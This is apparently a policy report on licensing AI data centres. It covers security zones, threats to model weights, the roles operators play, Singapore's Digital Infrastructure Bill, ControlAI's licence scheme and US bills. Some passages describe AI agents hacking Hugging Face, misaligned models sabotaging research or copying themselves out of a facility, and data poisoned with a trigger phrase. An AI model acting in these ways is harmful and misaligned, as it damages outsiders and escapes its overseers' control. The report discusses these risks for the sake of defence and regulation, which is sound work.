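# Security and Safety Requirements for Licensed AI Data Centres

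## What an AI data centre contains and what a licence would protect

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A facility licence is legal permission to operate a data centre. A regulator can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Several proposals would require a licence for any site that trains or runs frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To get and keep the licence, the operator would have to show that it can defend the site against cyber attack, control who and what enters the building, and contain, record and stop the models that run there. No jurisdiction appears to have a licence with all of these conditions, but some of them exist in a Singaporean law of October 2026, in the US government's terms for chip exports, and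 in voluntary draft technical standards.

The research organisation Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data centre if they are close together (usually within 10 km), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run specialised AI hardware. The largest in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and the AI developer Anthropic uses. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. The figure is an estimate, and Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site of this size can run many jobs in parallel or serve several users in separate partitions, which makes it harder to stop just one job or user.

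### The four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a voluntary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing environment into four zones, a scheme adapted from scientific supercomputers. The computing zone holds the accelerators (GPUs and other chips built for AI calculations) and the fast networks between them. The data storage zone holds datasets and saved models. The access zone connects the facility to outside networks, and administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone.

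Training a new model produces its weights, the numbers it learns from data. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Dedicated transfer machines in the access zone first bring in text, video and other raw material, which the storage zone holds. Computers in the computing zone convert this material into tokens, the small units that a model reads. The accelerators then train the model. Each handles a share of the calculation, and they constantly exchange gradients, which are corrections to the weights based on the latest batch of data. One kind of link joins the accelerators within a rack and another joins the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work as a single machine.

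Guo and Tomlinson write that at this density, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. The training software therefore saves frequent snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, to the storage zone and restarts from the latest one after a failure. Software in the management zone schedules the job, logs access to data and looks for anomalies. Administrators there can also reach each server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard. This lets them switch the server off and on or replace its firmware, whatever the main operating system is doing.

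Checkpoints and management systems are convenient, but they are also weak points. A checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out, so a thief can use it as well as the engineers can. The report also warns that an intruder in the management systems can spread damage across a whole cluster instead of one machine.

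Answering a user's request, which engineers call inference, uses the same zones differently. The request arrives at an AI gateway in the access zone. The gateway limits how much each user can send, filters content and routes the request to suitable servers. To produce each token of the answer, accelerators in the computing zone read the model's weights from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results from the text so far. If the answer depends on a company's own documents, the software fetches them from storage or an outside system and adds them to the prompt. The reply goes back through the gateway, and the operator often has to log both question and answer for security or audit. Monitoring tools in the management zone check prompts for attempts to hijack the model.

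Most traffic in a training run passes between accelerators inside the building, so a regulator could ask a site that only trains models to have very few outside connections as a condition of its licence. That condition would be harder for a site that serves the public to meet, because it has to accept input from strangers all day.

Guo and Tomlinson do not cover the perimeter, the building, the supply chain, the staff or the operational technology (the control systems behind power and cooling), which they leave to a separate effort. A facility licence would have to cover those too, since a thief could carry out a storage drive without using the network.

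### What is worth attacking

The weights are the most concentrated asset, because one set of files holds the result of an enormous training run. Training data is expensive to collect and often includes personal or confidential material. With the research code, a rival could use the developer's methods to build a comparable model without the weights. The hardware is valuable in itself, and an intruder who controls it can use it for their own work. Continuity of service becomes an asset once other organisations depend on a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attack on a widely used model that shuts down dozens of critical services across a country. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), which aims to protect against the most capable states, also lists as assets a model's inputs, through which an attacker could poison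 it, and its outputs, from which an attacker could train an imitation.

Security engineers describe the harm to such assets in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. It fails if an administrator copies a checkpoint and sells it to a foreign intelligence service. Because the developer still has its model, it may not notice the theft.

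Integrity means that data and software are what they should be. An attacker can break it by adding poisoned examples to the training data, so that the model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Integrity can also fail without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gives wrong arithmetic results without raising an error.

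Availability means that the system works when people need it. Attackers can flood the gateway with prompts that require unusually long computation until legitimate users get no answers. Disabling the cooling would have the same effect.

These aims can conflict. An operator that suspects an intruder can protect the weights by cutting every outside connection, but this also cuts off service to its customers. Halting a training run to investigate wastes computing time on very expensive machines. A licence that demanded all three aims without ranking them would leave the operator to guess which one the regulator wanted it to sacrifice.

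### Keeping attackers out and keeping models within limits

Cyber defence protects the facility's assets from attacks through networks and software, while physical security protects them from attacks through doors, cables, equipment and people on site. Safety architecture is the set of built-in controls that let the facility contain, record, limit and stop the models running in it. These controls must work even when there is no attacker and the person running the model is an authorised customer.

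Heim and colleagues similarly distinguish between a computing provider's roles as "securer" and "enforcer". As a securer, the provider helps prevent the theft of models and data. As an enforcer, it restricts a customer's access to computing power, refuses to run an unlicensed model, or disables a system that has begun to behave like a computer worm.

A site can do the first job very well and still be unable to do the second. A cloud facility might have good guards, vetted staff, verified firmware and no successful break-ins. A tenant (a customer that rents capacity) could take ten thousand accelerators there and turn on confidential computing, a hardware protection that keeps data unreadable to the host machine and its administrators during processing. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this technique, and they include the data centre's own operator among the parties it shuts out. If the tenant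 then used a model to break into hospital networks, none of the site's security measures would have failed. The operator could see power use, billing records and traffic volumes, but these might look like those of any other large inference job. It could cut the power to the hall, but it would have no evidence to justify doing so, and innocent tenants would lose service too.

How much such an operator could learn about a customer's work is partly an open question. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably use data they already hold to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to measure how much computation a customer has used. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to check finer details, such as which data went into a training run. They hope that confidential computing can eventually help by letting customers prove facts about their work without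 revealing the rest. The technology that hides the workload in the hospital example might therefore later be used to check it, but only if somebody builds that function and a regulator asks for it.

Even if an operator has an excellent emergency stop for every model in the building, a thief who copies a model's weights can run it somewhere else, where the stop does not work.

The two kinds of protection overlap where the model itself is the threat. Guo and Tomlinson regard autonomous AI agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors. Thiergart likewise treats a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) as an insider threat, because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility. Many defences against hostile states would also hinder such a model. But version 0.1 of the SL5 standard contains no measures specific to misaligned models,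 so an operator could meet it in full without any controls designed for them.

### What a licence is, and what it is not

Companies already show customers and governments many documents about the security of their data centres, but few of these are licences. The practical test of whether a document is a licence is who can refuse it and what happens after a refusal.

| Instrument | Who can refuse | What refusal does |
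|---|---|---|
| Facility licence | The regulator where the facility stands | The operator may not lawfully run the facility |
| Certification | An auditor or certification body | The operator lacks a credential and may lose customers, but can keep running |
| Voluntary standard | Nobody | Nothing; operators choose whether to follow it |
| Procurement condition | A customer, often a government department | The operator loses that customer's business |
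| Export authorisation | The government that controls export of the chips | The supplier may not ship the chips; the facility can run on hardware it lawfully has |

The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) creates a licence in the strict sense, because providing a major data centre or cloud service without one is an offence, with a fine of up to S$100,000. The regulator may refuse an application on grounds of public interest or national security. The fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier site, but a company that needs banks and customers could hardly operate while openly breaking the law. By contrast, a cloud provider that does not meet Impact Level 6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for handling secret data, cannot take on that work but can still serve other customers.

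The same text can move from one row of the table to another. Zaidi (2026) reported in *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres* that mandatory baseline requirements will replace voluntary standards in Singapore. The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation* adds that the authorities want to recognise existing industry certifications. An auditor's certificate may therefore become part of the evidence for a licence, though the regulator would still decide whether to refuse one.

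### Who would have to comply

A regulator also needs to know who holds the licence. The operator runs the data centre, the tenant rents capacity in it, and the developer builds the AI model. One company may fill all three roles. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which governs energy reporting, gives usable legal definitions of the three common arrangements for running a data centre.

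In an in-house site (an "enterprise data centre" in the regulation), one company manages both the building and the computing for its own needs. Meta's Prometheus is an example, since Epoch AI lists Meta as both owner and user. Such a company can carry out any order a regulator gives, but no outside provider sees what it does. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by describing its computing as internal. Singapore's definition of a data centre facility service leaves roughly this gap, because it excludes a service that only the operator uses, unless the operator sells cloud computing from it.

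In colocation, the operator supplies space, security, network access, power and cooling, while customers install and manage their own servers. The operator can lock the doors and cut the electricity, but it normally cannot access the servers' management controllers or update their firmware. A licence condition about either would therefore have no effect unless it also bound the customer.

A cloud operator (the regulation's term is "co-hosting") also provides the servers, the storage and part of the software, and the customer runs its own applications on top. New Carlisle and Colossus 1 both fit this pattern. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses it, although SpaceXAI develops competing models. Heim and colleagues stress that the provider and the customer share responsibility for security, since a provider's defences achieve little if the AI company is careless with its own accounts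 and code. The parties also don't fully trust each other. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way dilemma in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from sabotage, and operators want protection from malicious code that tenants might bring in.

Real sites mix these arrangements. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe is building eight buildings for Oracle and OpenAI and two more next door for Microsoft (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). TechSpot reported that Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital raised $15 billion for the eight buildings, and put Oracle's spending on chips at about $40 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as owner of the chips but not as operator of the facility, and OpenAI as the user. If Crusoe runs the buildings, a licence that bound Crusoe alone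 would cover physical access, power and cooling. Orders about firmware would have to go to Oracle, and only OpenAI could report what its models were doing.

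## The argument for licensing facilities as well as developers

A law that regulated only AI developers would bind OpenAI at Abilene, because its models run there. It would not bind Oracle, which owns the chips, or Crusoe, which is putting up the buildings. Heim and colleagues want duties on computing providers to complement the rules for developers. The case for adding them rests on five premises:

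1. Developers train and run frontier models at a small number of large sites.
2. Theft, sabotage or loss of control at one of these sites would harm people who have no part in running it.
3. The operator can do protective work that the developer cannot do, or that nobody should trust the developer to do alone.
4. Contracts, liability and voluntary standards produce too little of this work.
5. A regulator can specify what the operator must do and check that it has done it.

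Anyone who accepts all five claims has a reason to make a site's licence depend on this work. But some of the claims are weaker than others. Frontier AI may not stay concentrated in a few places, and most of the regulators who would do the checking do not exist yet.

### Concentration in a few large sites

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that regulators could concentrate on the world's five to ten biggest companies. He compares AI with nuclear technology, where each sensitive export-controlled good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The amount of computation required also limits the number of companies. OpenAI used about 10,000 times more computation to train GPT-4 than GPT-2, and Belfield thought another jump of that size possible by 2030. It would take a data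 centre drawing about 5 gigawatts, roughly five times the computing load of New Carlisle, and no university or start-up could pay for one.

Belfield's list of developments that would undermine this picture includes advances in distributed training, which means spreading one training run over many sites. Today the chips have to sit close together because they exchange gradients constantly. If developers learned to train with much less communication, they could divide a run among buildings that each looked unremarkable. In response to this possibility, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes restricting research on distributed training. It also proposes moving every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. A facility licence cannot restrict research, but it would still cover a run split between two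 enormous sites, because both would need licences. It fails if the sites are too small to need one, so its effectiveness depends heavily on where the legislature sets the threshold.

Falling costs are a harder objection to answer. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that better hardware and algorithms keep reducing the cost of reaching any given capability. Eventually too many people can afford it for anyone to police them, so licensing would delay its spread by a few years at most.

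This seems right for any fixed capability but is less convincing about the frontier. The same improvements also help the company with the largest site, so the most capable model at any time will probably still appear there first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that computing power also determines how many copies of a model a developer can run after training. A small group with last year's frontier model and a hundred chips cannot run a cyber campaign with a million simultaneous agents. But a hundred chips are enough if the danger lies in one good answer to a question about making a pathogen. Licensing large facilities can therefore control where a dangerous capability first appears and who can use it on a huge scale. It can also give others time to prepare, but it cannot stop the capability from eventually spreading.

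### Harm to outsiders

An AI system has already harmed a company that had no part in running it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two members of Congress cited the incident as an example of AI launching cyberattacks without humans noticing or intervening.

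A sceptic could reply that the agents did this and the building they ran in was incidental, so the law should deal with the company that made them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues that a frontier AI statute should cover large developers as corporate entities, rather than particular models or uses. US law has regulated companies as entities for centuries. A government could then require developers to use only secure data centres and leave them to find suitable operators.

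Licensing only developers would work well at an in-house site, where the developer and the operator are the same company. At a rented site, the developer has only the powers its contract gives it. It can ask for better locks, but it may have no right to see the guards' background checks or the access logs for a hall it shares with competitors.

Licensing only developers works worst after a theft. Suppose a criminal group steals a model's weights and rents ten thousand accelerators under a false name to run the model. The group would not register as a developer, and the original developer has lost control of the copy. The only law-abiding company still in contact with the thieves is the operator that rents them the machines. A duty on the operator could matter a great deal, provided the operator had some way to notice the misuse.

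### The four roles of an operator

Heim and colleagues add the roles of record keeper and verifier to those of securer and enforcer. When a customer rents 20,000 accelerators for three months, for example, the provider acts as a record keeper by collecting and keeping information about who the customer is and how much computing it uses, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. As a verifier, the provider checks what the customer has declared, such as whether it has reported a training run large enough for the law to require a report. If the customer has broken the rules or lacks a required licence, the provider can then act as enforcer.

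Heim and colleagues treat keeping records and reporting them to the government as separate duties. They think that in many cases the provider should hold the information and release it only under an existing legal power such as a warrant, though regulators might want automatic reports of very large training runs.

Other industries already work like this. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding, and banks do similar work against money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes applying banks' identity checks to compute providers. Licensing facilities would also give governments a second source of information. Heim and colleagues note that officials rely largely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Regulators would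 also have fewer places to visit, because one provider typically serves several AI firms.

One difficulty with licensing facilities is that operators see little of their tenants' work. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes their access as minimal, which is appropriate for customers with trade secrets or personal data. A cloud provider can at least measure how much computation a customer uses, while a colocation operator may know only how much power each hall consumes. At Abilene, a duty to record computing use would therefore make more sense for Oracle than for Crusoe.

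An operator can thus do a lot to secure a site and can certainly cut a customer off. The *Increased Compute Efficiency* paper cites Amazon's cloud division, which banned the social media site Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The premise is weakest for detailed verification, which would currently require access to the customer's code and data.

A second source of information is also only useful if it is independent. Many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, and an in-house operator that reports on its own developer adds nothing. In the United States, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework not yet introduced as a bill, would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI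 Companies* (2026) reports that she aims to prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. A side effect would be to make data centre operators independent of developers. The remedy is drastic, since a company like Meta would presumably have to give up either its models or its data centres. The framework also does not yet define "AI company".

### What the market provides without a licence

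Large cloud companies already spend heavily on security. Heim and colleagues accept that these companies have strong business reasons to do so, because customers would leave a provider that lost their data. They also accept that a big provider can spread the cost over many clients. It is fair to ask, then, why the law should interfere.

The usual economic argument is that the developer and the data centre operator bear only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a model, and that the theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. A new security system would halve the chance and cost $200 million a year. It would save the developer an average of only $50 million a year, so the developer would not pay the operator to install it. The system would still be well worth having because it would save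 outsiders another $500 million a year on average, but they are not parties to the contract between the developer and the operator.

The limited evidence on actual security levels fits this reasoning. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3 on RAND's scale, the level at which a developer could probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Companies may have improved since then.

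Liability could in principle close the gap by making the responsible company pay the other $50 billion. But someone would have to trace the damage to a particular stolen copy and a particular breach, and no court can collect more than the company has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a proposed framework for frontier AI, calls liability the hardest part to define, because the proposal states it as a single principle without a workable standard.

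MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Senator Adam Schiff's argument that, under voluntary commitments, companies that put safety first risk falling behind those that do not. The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments, and the president has described an agreement on AI safety principles as "morally binding".

Even if the market provides too little security, licensing could do harm by keeping out newcomers. AI as Normal Technology expects licensing to concentrate the industry, and a small cloud company would certainly find it harder than Amazon to pay for a compliance department. Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect on competition, because their measures would apply only to providers that can support very large AI workloads, costing tens of millions of dollars or more. That is a reasonable answer if the licence covers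 only huge sites, but it does not work if a government sets a low threshold to catch developers who split their training runs. Lowering the threshold prevents more of this evasion but also burdens more small operators.

### Whether a regulator could do the job

US rules already require physical and cyber protections at data centres that hold health records or defence data. Heim and colleagues suggest enforcing similar rules for AI through chartering or registration, on the model of American banks, which cannot accept federally insured deposits without a charter. Belfield would at first have companies only tell the government how they protect their sites, then add binding standards and audits for the largest data centres as models became more dangerous. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

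Writing such rules is easier than finding people to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, expects a proposed pre-release test for models to be only as binding as capacity allows at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI. A facility regulator would have the same problem, though it would have few sites to visit. It would also need different staff, because someone who can evaluate a language model may know nothing about door controllers or cooling pumps.

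Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is another risk. AI companies already try to shape the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. This was lobbying rather than capture, but a regulator that depended on a handful of companies for its expertise would face the same pressure every day. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones. Capture is as much a danger for developer licences as for facility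 licences, so it is an objection to licensing in general rather than to licensing facilities in particular.

Developers can't move a gigawatt site abroad, but they could also build their next one in a country with weaker rules or rent capacity there. Heim and colleagues say that, for this reason, their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. Belfield proposes using chips as leverage, by allowing exports of the most advanced ones only to countries whose regulation an international agency has certified. This could work as long as a few companies make all the chips and the chips stay where suppliers send them. The second condition looks doubtful. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that a company called Megaspeed had allegedly diverted to China, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

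### ControlAI's compute licence

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed one of the few schemes with a separate licence for data centres. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for 20 years. The first phase includes licensing and bans on AI systems that improve other AIs or can escape from their environment. The plan would require cloud providers to check their customers' identities and to be able to shut models down.

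*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's brief for governments, proposes three licences. Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) to train. To get it, they would submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. Cloud providers and data centres operating at speeds above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

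The speed threshold for data centres is very low. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training, so about 100 of them would reach the threshold. A site at that speed would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to train a model at the 10^25-operation threshold, even if its chips ran constantly.

A low limit makes it difficult to evade the licence by splitting a run. Consider a developer that wants to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, with its chips doing useful work 40% of the time:

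10^26 ÷ (8.64 million seconds × 0.4) ≈ 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second

If the limit were 10^17, a developer using only unlicensed sites would need to connect about 290 of them, each just below the limit, compared with three if the limit were 10^19. But the lower limit would also cover many universities and small companies that own a hundred chips and have no prospect of training a frontier model, so Heim and colleagues' reassurance about competition would not apply to them.

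The compute licence is also narrower than its name might suggest. Its stated purpose is to prevent the use of large-scale computing for unregulated AI development, and ControlAI's brief gives no specific requirements for guards, network defences or the protection of weights. An AI Safety Board could order a model to be shut down, but the brief does not specify what equipment a data centre must have to carry out the order. The brief would also forbid AI systems that can escape their designated environment, which would seem to require strong containment at the site, but the prohibition applies to the systems and the penalties apply to their developers.

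Readers raised several objections when ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path*. One wrote that regulating and monitoring large data centres would not easily block improvements in algorithms, so the problem of falling costs would remain. Another worried that a provider or developer would hesitate to use a kill switch if doing so would cost it a lot of money, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if it was used needlessly. A third thought that the ban on AIs improving other AIs would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The plan would also be hard to apply in China, where regulators have little independence and local officials have good reason to protect data centres that bring in investment.

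ControlAI does not want to stop people building data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI leaders Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new data centres in the United States because it would not directly address the risks and would still allow dangerous AI to be built.

### The bills before Congress

At the start of December 2026, three major bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress or in draft. None is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None of the duties they list would apply to anyone simply for operating a data centre.

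The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced it as a separate bill in July. Its main provisions would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to WLRN, the July version would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards.

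The original draft shows how a data centre operator can fall outside such a law. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft placed binding duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model. A company that only runs data centres for others has not trained a frontier model, so it would be exempt however large it became.

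Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licence, but for models rather than facilities. A developer would need approval before releasing a model. This is late for security, because the weights exist from the first checkpoint and a thief could take them months before the developer applied for approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, comes closest to regulating the facility. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, and if CAISI limited how much a developer could use, somebody would have to measure it. The operator's records would be a natural source, but Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on operators to keep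 them. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

If a developer refuses an order to halt a model, or has lost control of the model, officials would have to turn to whoever can switch off the machines. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies that develop advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend it or shut it down, but WLRN's summary again mentions only developers. At a rented site, the government might have to ask for help from a landlord that had never had to prepare for such a request.

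## What existing licences and authorisations demand of data centres

Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. From 2027, large data centres there will have to follow a regulator's orders as a condition of doing business. The orders will cover keeping digital services secure and running, and nothing in the bill as introduced deals with stopping an AI model. Two other regimes resemble a facility licence: US export conditions that the government has said it will not enforce, and a British bill that was still before the House of Lords in the autumn.

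### Singapore's two licences

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, will issue one licence for security and resilience and another for environmental performance.

Under the bill, the security licence is a "major FDI licence", where FDI stands for foundational digital infrastructure. A data centre that serves outside customers needs one if its critical IT load is 10 megawatts or more. Critical IT load is the maximum power the site is designed to supply to its computing and network equipment, so leaving racks empty does not bring a site below the threshold. A cloud provider needs the licence if it has earned an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore over the past three years. Only revenue from rented computing and rented software platforms counts towards that sum, not revenue from finished applications. The provider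 does not have to be located in Singapore or own a building there.

The environmental licence, or "DC licence", applies to data centres of 3 megawatts or more, whether the operator serves customers or only itself. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* compares 3 megawatts to the demand of a major suburban mall. The exceptions are sites that the government or a public authority runs on its own premises, university sites dedicated to research, and sites that telecoms, electricity and gas companies use for their licensed business. A colocation operator with 10 megawatts will need both this licence and the security licence. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centres are large enough for the security licence.

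The main requirement of the DC licence at first will be a limit on power usage effectiveness, the total power a site uses divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. IMDA has not yet set the limit. Some of IMDA's other powers under the licence would also suit an AI regulator. For example, a licensee must tell IMDA within seven days of learning that someone has acquired 5% of its shares or votes, which would help to reveal a hostile investor. The licence must also state the critical IT load at which the site may run, and IMDA can reduce that figure as a sanction. If it cut a site from 40 megawatts to 20, the operator would have to switch off roughly half its accelerators. Parliament gave IMDA this power to enforce environmental and economic promises, but it would work equally well to limit a training run.

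### What the security licence requires

Section 15 requires a security licensee to protect its service against physical and cyber threats, reduce the likelihood of unexpected interruptions, have plans to restore the service after a disaster, and notify IMDA of cyber incidents and disruptions. Each duty contains the phrase "as may be prescribed", so its content depends on regulations that IMDA has not yet made.

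The law does not yet specify whether a 30-megawatt site needs guards at night, how long its backup power must last, or how quickly its operator must report a break-in. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) also leaves open how IMDA will measure IT load and count revenue. The ministry expects the detailed rules to draw on Singapore's existing voluntary guidelines. After Singtel's results briefing in November, The Business Times' *Upgrade or retire* reported that technical standards and compliance requirements were still not final. Once the law takes effect, existing operators will have six months to apply for their licences and can keep running while IMDA considers the applications.

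MDDI intends the duties to apply only to what the operator directly controls, so in a colocation site they will not cover customers' equipment, including the servers that hold model weights. If the Abilene data centre were in Singapore, a security licence held by Crusoe would not cover Oracle's machines. Oracle might need its own licence as a cloud provider, but only if it earned enough from users in Singapore, and a business counts as a user in Singapore only if it is incorporated or registered there. Revenue from renting the whole site to an American developer might therefore not count.

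IMDA can set detailed requirements through codes of practice, and MDDI plans separate codes for cloud and colocation sites. IMDA can waive a code for a particular licensee. It can also issue written directions to follow a code, fix a failure or undergo an audit, but it must normally let the licensee comment before issuing a direction.

A licensee that neglects its section 15 duties faces a financial penalty of up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, but the maximum for disobeying a written direction is only S$100,000. The lower maximum could matter if IMDA puts most of the technical detail in codes, because the bill's explanatory statement describes directions as the way to enforce codes. IMDA might still be able to use the larger penalty, since section 16 obliges licensees to follow the codes. Running a major service without a licence carries a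 fine of up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction, so the fines would total less than S$4 million if it continued for a year.

IMDA can also suspend a licence for up to a year or revoke it. It must give the licensee a chance to be heard, and the order cannot take effect until at least 14 days after the licensee receives it. Two weeks is far too long if an AI model is copying itself to other machines, though it is reasonable notice for a business with thousands of customers.

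Section 18 lets the responsible minister order any person or organisation to take emergency measures. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$50,000, or both. But the minister can use this power only against a serious and imminent threat that arises from "a threat to the continuous provision" of a major service. If AI agents in a licensed data centre break into the controls of its cooling system, the service might fail, so the minister could order the operator or the agents' developer to stop them. If the same agents attack hospitals abroad without disrupting the data centre, section 18 does not seem to apply. The government would need another power, perhaps one in the Cybersecurity Act 2018, from which the drafters adapted section 18.

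### A developer's own training site

A developer could build a 50-megawatt site in Singapore, fill it with its own accelerators and use it only to train its own models. The site would be well above the 10-megawatt threshold, but the security licence covers services, so it would apply only if the developer provided one of the two listed in the Schedule to the bill.

One of the Schedule's two entries is a "data centre facility service" at a site of at least 10 megawatts. The definition includes hosting another party's computers, and it includes a site that the operator uses solely to provide cloud computing to unrelated parties. It excludes any other service that only the operator uses. Our developer does not host other parties' computers or sell cloud computing, so the exclusion applies. The other entry is for cloud services with enough revenue from Singapore, and the developer has no such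 revenue. It would therefore not need the security licence, whether its site was 50 megawatts or 500.

MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) likewise states that the security licence does not cover data centres used solely for the operator's own internal purposes. The developer would still need a DC licence, so it would have to report on its energy efficiency, but this law would not require it to report the theft of a frontier model.

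The result fits the law's aim of preventing failures like the one in October 2023, when a cooling fault disrupted several banks. A halted training run does not interrupt banking, so a security licence for AI could not use the same definition unchanged. Singapore is unlikely to host the largest training sites, because all its data centres together have about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity and New Carlisle alone could use about 1 gigawatt. But the law's drafters adapted the definition from a European cybersecurity directive, and other countries could easily do the same.

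The answer is less certain if the developer finishes training and starts running a public chatbot from the site. A chatbot is probably finished software, so its revenue would not count towards the S$100 million. However, the definition of a data centre facility service refers to cloud computing in general, and under the Schedule, finished software is a category of cloud computing. If a chatbot meets that definition, a site that only ran a chatbot would need the security licence.

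The bill does not make clear whether a site that both trained models and ran the chatbot would need a licence. It covers a service "used solely by the party operating the data centre" for selling cloud computing to others. If "solely" means that only the operator uses the service, the site would need a licence. If it means that the service has no other purpose, the developer could avoid the licence by training models in one of the halls. The first reading seems more sensible because the second would give operators a reason to add unrelated work, but IMDA should settle the point before anyone invests based on either reading.

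Company structure alone could also determine whether a data centre needs the security licence. If a subsidiary owned and ran the building and its parent company owned the computers, the subsidiary would be hosting the computers of "a party other than the party operating the data centre". On a literal reading, it would need the licence. However, MDDI described the draft bill as covering sites that serve parties unrelated to the operator, which suggests that the subsidiary would not need one.

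Section 27 allows IMDA to attach "any conditions" it decides on to the DC licence, so it might be able to close the gap by requiring a training site to guard its weights. The developer would object that this part of the law is about energy and water, and that the codes and most of the directions it allows are limited to those subjects. The appeal would go to the minister, whose decision is final. Even if the minister upheld the condition, the penalty for breaking it might be small. A developer that sold its models only abroad could have almost no turnover in Singapore, so the maximum penalty would be S$1 million.

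### The US guidelines for validated end users

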